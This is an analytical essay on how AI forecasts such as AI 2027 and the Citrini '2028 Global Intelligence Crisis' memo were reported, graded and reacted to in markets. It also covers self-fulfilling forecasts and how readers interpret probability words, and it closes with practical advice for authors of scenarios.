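In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The group replied with a list of mistakes in the coverage. Some reporters had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Several had compared the year previously given as most likely with the new model's output on median inputs. They had also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs, which the website showed by default.

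The *Post* also compared the old likeliest year with Kokotajlo's new median, which made the delay look like three and a half years, from the middle of 2027 to December 2030. His median had moved by two and a half years. The newspapers were right that he had moved his date back, but they exaggerated the delay by about a year.

The authors accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't prominently reported their old medians or their new most likely year. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. They also published a table that lists the most likely year, the median and the model's output separately for each milestone. They made these changes nine months after publication, when most people who would read the scenario had probably already done so.

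By April 2026 Kokotajlo had reversed more than half of the delay, and in August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. The August update also settled whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary notes had implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming that they did not. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so an August date and an older one may rest on different assumptions.

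### Grading the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared, for each measure, the actual pace of progress in 2025 with the pace in the story. Overall, progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 percent, up from 72 | 74.5 percent |
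| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the authors combined the measures. They averaged within categories, such as benchmarks and computing power, and then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure, arguing that computing power is less informative than what AI can do. That is reasonable, but their choice would have been easier to defend if they had published the scoring rule with the story.

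They also found a mistake in a graph they had shared of the length of coding tasks that AI could handle. Progress had been 66 percent as fast as the curve on the graph, but 104 percent as fast as the curve their own model implied. For ten months, a reader who checked the story against the graph would have concluded that AI was falling behind.

In the story, the explosion of AI research begins 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. If progress continues at 65 percent of the story's pace, as scored for 2025, those 21 months become 32, and the explosion would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power to slow. The calculation assumes that the explosion will follow the earlier, ordinary progress after a predictable interval. The 2025 scores can't test that assumption, because AI had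 hardly begun to speed up its own development.

In August the authors raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may be due to a change of method, because they had dropped the older benchmark and computing predictions from the list. They saw no sign that China was merging its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the story in mid-2026, but the story's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the seven months they measured.

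### What the detail was worth

Critics of AI 2027 argue that its format made it seem more authoritative than its evidence justified. It names its AI models, dates events to the month and comes with research supplements, including the timelines model whose faults titotal exposed. Readers who can't follow that model may still be reassured that it exists. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model.

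The defence of a detailed scenario is that critics can check it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, although it puts the chance of that prediction coming true at about 6 percent. It also says that intermediate predictions would have helped people tell sooner whether Anthropic was right. AI 2027 has dozens of intermediate predictions, which made the scorecard possible.

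The story also reached officials. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and on 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management. Neither event is evidence that officials understood how uncertain the dates were. The critics are probably right about some readers and the defenders about others. People who worked through the supplements could find mistakes and check the predictions against events, while people who saw only the headlines learned that somebody had predicted the end of the world and then moved the date later.

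### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on the newsletter site Substack on 22 February 2026. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, developed the idea with the investor Alap Shah, and they wrote it as a memo looking back from June 2028. In the scenario, AI works so well that companies replace office workers with it. Those workers stop spending, so other companies cut costs by buying more AI. Software firms and well-paid homeowners default on their loans. Unemployment passes 10 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38 percent.

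Citrini wrote in the preface to its scenario, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, that it aimed to explore a neglected scenario and prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes with large losses. By the next day, Invezz had published *Citrini research* (2026) under the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the scenario "highly speculative" financial fiction, but a few paragraphs later wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in lending.

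On the Monday, shares fell across the market, but several other things had happened too.

| What fell | By how much | In the essay? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, American Express | Over 6.5 percent | Yes | |
| KKR, Blackstone | At least 6 percent | Yes | |
| Uber, Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4 percent | Yes | |
| A fund of software companies | 4.8 percent | Some of its companies | The writer Nassim Taleb warned of software bankruptcies |
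| IBM | 13 percent | No | Anthropic announced help with COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines |
| S&P 500 | 1 percent | The whole market | President Trump had raised tariffs to 15 percent |

Most of these figures come from Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* and from The Edge Singapore. heise online's *Nervous stock markets* notes that the essay did not mention IBM, whose shares fell so far. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) covers the tariffs, which Trump had raised after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. Investors were already nervous. Technology shares had been falling in bursts since Anthropic released a set of office tools on 30 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026). Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports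 that the S&P 500 lost 1.6 percent on 12 February, more than on the Monday after the essay.

Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* says the essay erased $300 billion in market value, without allowing for other causes. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more carefully says that fiction "partly caused" the dip. A fair estimate of the essay's effect would compare the companies it names with similar ones that van Geelen and Shah left out. The named payment and delivery companies fell several times as far as the market, so the essay probably had a real effect.

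### The rebuttal and the author's reaction

Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, Flight's *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of work "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, when economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead. The essay had claimed no such certainty, so this criticism did not apply to it.

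Flight's other arguments were stronger. In the story, AI begins to cause layoffs in early 2026, but he noted that job adverts for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year. He also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than the world was using, and that this demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. He added that the crisis could happen only if the owners of AI spent almost none of their profits.

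*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), published two weeks later, models much the same crisis formally and suggests that the last argument goes too far. For spending to fall as income shifts to owners, they need only spend less of each dollar than workers do. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 40. If workers' share of income drops from 60 to 50 percent, spending drops from 70 to 65 cents per dollar of output, or about 7 percent. Output would have to grow by nearly 8 percent to make up for it, unless investment or government spending filled the gap. Chen's model also allows for new kinds of work, and if AI creates them fast enough there is no crisis. The dispute is therefore about speed, which neither the essay nor the rebuttal could settle.

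Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he hadn't expected the market to react and wouldn't have made the essay free if he had, according to Fahrutdinov, in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*. He thought the essay had set off investors who were already anxious. His firm had no bets against DoorDash or American Express, and its model portfolio held AI companies such as Nvidia. But Prof G Media reports that Shah's hedge fund did have bets against companies it expected AI to disrupt. Readers needed to know about those bets before they read the story. A summary of van Geelen's interview, Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), gives the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 percent. That number would have been much more useful in the preface than in a podcast six days later.

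### How an unlikely future can move a price

Commentators found it absurd that fiction could move shares, but investors don't have to expect a disaster to pay less because of it. Suppose that a delivery company's share is worth $100 if AI leaves its business alone and $20 if the memo's future arrives. If investors give that future a 2 percent chance, the share is worth

0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 20 = $98.40

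If the essay persuades investors that the chance is 7 percent, the share falls by 4 percent to $94.40, though they still think it 93 percent likely that nothing like the scenario will happen. A rise in the chance from 40 to 45 percent would also lower the price by $4, so the fall shows that investors now think the scenario more likely, but not how likely they think it is.

Losses also matter more in some futures than in others. An investor who might lose a job in the same crisis would value a dollar in that future more highly than a dollar today. If investors count each dollar in the crisis double, they multiply its probability by two and then rescale so that the weights add up to one:

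before: (0.98 × 100 + 0.04 × 20) / 1.02 = $96.86

after: (0.93 × 100 + 0.14 × 20) / 1.07 = $89.53

The same small change in belief now lowers the price by 7.6 percent. Fear of the crisis can also raise the price of other shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people buy AI companies' shares partly as insurance, since those shares should do well if AI takes their jobs. A high price for AI shares therefore doesn't prove that investors expect mass unemployment either.

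This shows that the fall could have been rational, but it doesn't show that it was. The essay contained hardly any new facts, and a story can raise people's estimates without giving them a good reason to raise them. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Claudio Irigoyen, a Bank of America economist, compared the episode to a bank run that starts with a false rumour. In a run, people can sensibly sell something they think is sound, because they expect everyone else to sell.

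### Forecasts that change what they describe

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose that the education ministry publishes a probability p that software graduates will struggle to find work in 2031. The higher the number, the fewer students enrol, and the easier it is for the rest to find jobs. Say that the true chance is

60 percent − p/2

A forecaster who ignores the students' reaction will publish 60 percent, and the chance will then drop to 30. To be right after publication, the forecaster has to publish 40 percent, because publishing that number lowers the chance by 20 points, from 60 to 40. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a number exists as long as the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Finding it is much harder, because the forecaster has to know how people will react.

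More than one forecast can also be right once published. If a respected forecaster gives a bank a 5 percent chance of failing, depositors may stay calm, and 5 percent is right. If the same forecaster had said 90 percent, they would have rushed to withdraw their money, and 90 percent would have been right too. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain what he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. AI scenarios could work the same way. An official who reads about China stealing a model and racing America to superintelligence may conclude that America has to race, which would make the race more likely. The AI Futures Project's later Plan A at least gives the same official an alternative to aim for.

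A successful warning can also look wrong afterwards. If governments slow AI down because of AI 2027, its dates will turn out to be too early. The condition AI 2027 added in August accounts for this, but it also means that nobody can score the dates if governments intervene. AI 2027 could fix that by adding a second forecast, of the chance that governments will slow AI down.

The Citrini essay soon had its own betting market on Kalshi, which reported that traders first put the chance of a "Citrini scenario" before July 2028 at about 10 percent, and within weeks at over 30 percent. Kalshi's writer took the price as a sign that the threat was more plausible than some people thought. But the market exists because of the essay, and many of the traders had presumably read it, so the price is not independent evidence for the scenario.

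The terms of the bet are also looser than its name. It pays out if any three of five things happen:

- Unemployment passes 10 percent.
- The S&P 500 drops by more than 30 percent.
- House prices in any of six large cities fall by more than 10 percent in a year.
- Workers' share of national income drops below 50 percent.
- Prices fall over a year.

None of the five mentions AI, so an ordinary financial crisis could settle the bet as a yes. The price was still 29 percent in mid-June, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), nearly double the top of van Geelen's own range.

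News coverage can strengthen the loop. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) found that in the three days after a market's price moved by at least five points, news articles cited its odds about a third more often than usual. People who learn about odds from the news will therefore hear most about the ones that have just jumped, perhaps for no good reason. The paper didn't find this increase for technology markets, possibly because reporters cover product launches anyway, so the effect may matter less for questions about AI products than for those about elections.

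### Whether readers understand labels and probability words

Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Announcers said several times that it was a drama, and some listeners panicked anyway. Historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, but surveys at the time found that people who tuned in late were much more likely to take the play for news. A notice at the start of a scenario likewise misses people who first see it through a headline or a screenshot, as most now do.

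The label may not protect even the readers who see it. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more their beliefs shifted to match the story, and it made little difference whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. In 2010 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang warned people that they were about to read some false information. The warning reduced the information's influence but didn't remove it, and a specific explanation of how false information lingers worked better than a general caution. A scenario's label could likewise be specific, such as "We think this has a one in eight chance, and the weakest step is the third", rather than a general caution such as "This is not a prediction".

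Publishers can influence the headlines about their scenarios. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release claimed that one thing caused another but the study had shown only a correlation, 81 percent of the stories exaggerated in the same way, compared with 18 percent when the release was accurate. Some of that gap may be due to differences in topic, but it suggests that many reporters repeat the claims in press releases.

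People interpret the same probability words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Organisations have since defined such words, but their definitions differ. "Likely" means at least 66 percent to the IPCC, 55 to 80 percent to American intelligence agencies and 55 to 75 percent to British ones.

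Defining probability terms helps readers less than one would hope. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability the words conveyed. Even with the definitions at hand, many took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90 percent, to mean a probability much closer to 50 percent. They did better when the number appeared next to the word, and a later study in 24 countries found the same. None of these experiments used a long scenario about AI, so putting numbers next to the words is worth trying there but may not work.

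### Six things to do before and after publishing

1. **Put the kind of scenario in the title.** A headline writer may read nothing else. Chen's subtitle begins "A Macro-Financial Stress Test", which is hard to turn into a prediction. In 2011 the consultancy behind Oliver Wyman's *The State Of The Financial Services Industry 2011* (2011) invented a financial crisis and called it "The financial crisis of 2015: an avoidable history". "Avoidable" tells readers what the authors want, though the year will still attract attention. A title that consists mainly of a year, like AI 2027, invites everyone to check back on 1 January 2028.

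2. **Give the mode, the median and the range together, for one defined event.** For the software milestone from the start, this would be: "The likeliest year is 2028, with a 16 percent chance. We think it is as likely as not to have happened by 2031. There is one chance in four that it comes after 2035 or never." If authors disagree, each should have a line. Any condition, such as no government slowdown, belongs in the same place.

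3. **Publish a rival scenario of equal detail.** AI 2027 has two endings, but they share every event up to the autumn of 2027, so a reader who takes both seriously still comes away expecting very powerful AI that year. A proper rival would have had AI progress stall in 2026. Outsiders sometimes write the rival, as with Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*. It identifies the assumption that holds up the Citrini story, which is that companies race ahead while governments and other institutions do nothing. But by then the shares had already fallen.

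4. **Mark which claims are evidence and which are invention.** Past and present facts need a source, while invented events need a different typeface or a note in the margin, so that they stay marked in a screenshot. Authors should also disclose any investment that would gain if readers believed the story.

5. **Set a review date, and an event that would bring it forward.** The AI Futures Project's plan to update every quarter is a good model, even though its second-quarter update came out in August.

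6. **Grade it in public.** The scoring rule should come out with the scenario, so that nobody can choose it afterwards. Someone other than the authors should do the grading if possible. Chen has made this easier by listing eleven predictions and what would show each to be false.

### One passage, revised

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* opens on a morning in June 2028. Unemployment has just been reported at 10.2 percent, 0.3 points worse than expected. Shares have dropped 2 percent on the news and are down 38 percent from their peak in October 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index passed 30,000. The passage then looks back to the first layoffs, in early 2026. It is effective partly because it reads like a real market report, and nothing in it shows which parts are true.

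| Claim | What it is | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10.2 percent in June 2028 | Invention | The authors' likeliest figure, their median and the chance of passing 10 percent |
| Shares down 38 percent | Invention | Why 38; the S&P 500 fell 57 percent between 2007 and 2009 |
| AI began to cause layoffs in early 2026 | A claim about the present | The evidence for it, and the rising job adverts against it |
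| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 by October 2026 | A checkable forecast | A date for grading it |

A revised version could be titled "A stress scenario: what if AI succeeds and the economy doesn't?" The probabilities below are invented, except the one in eight, which is the midpoint of van Geelen's range.

"We chose this severe scenario to test investments. We think the most likely unemployment rate in June 2028 is 4.5 percent. Our median is 5 percent, and we put the chance of a rate above 10 percent at about one in eight. A second story of the same length describes a 2028 in which companies hire more people because AI makes their work cheaper. Invented events are in italics. *In June 2028 unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and shares are 38 percent below their peak.* Companies had already blamed some layoffs on AI before we wrote this, but adverts for software engineers have risen by 11 percent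 in a year, which counts against our story. One of us manages a fund that gains if software companies lose value. We will grade this scenario in November 2026, or sooner if unemployment passes 6 percent."

Fewer people would have shared this version, which would have hurt a firm that depends on subscriptions, but Invezz would have struggled to draw its headline from it.
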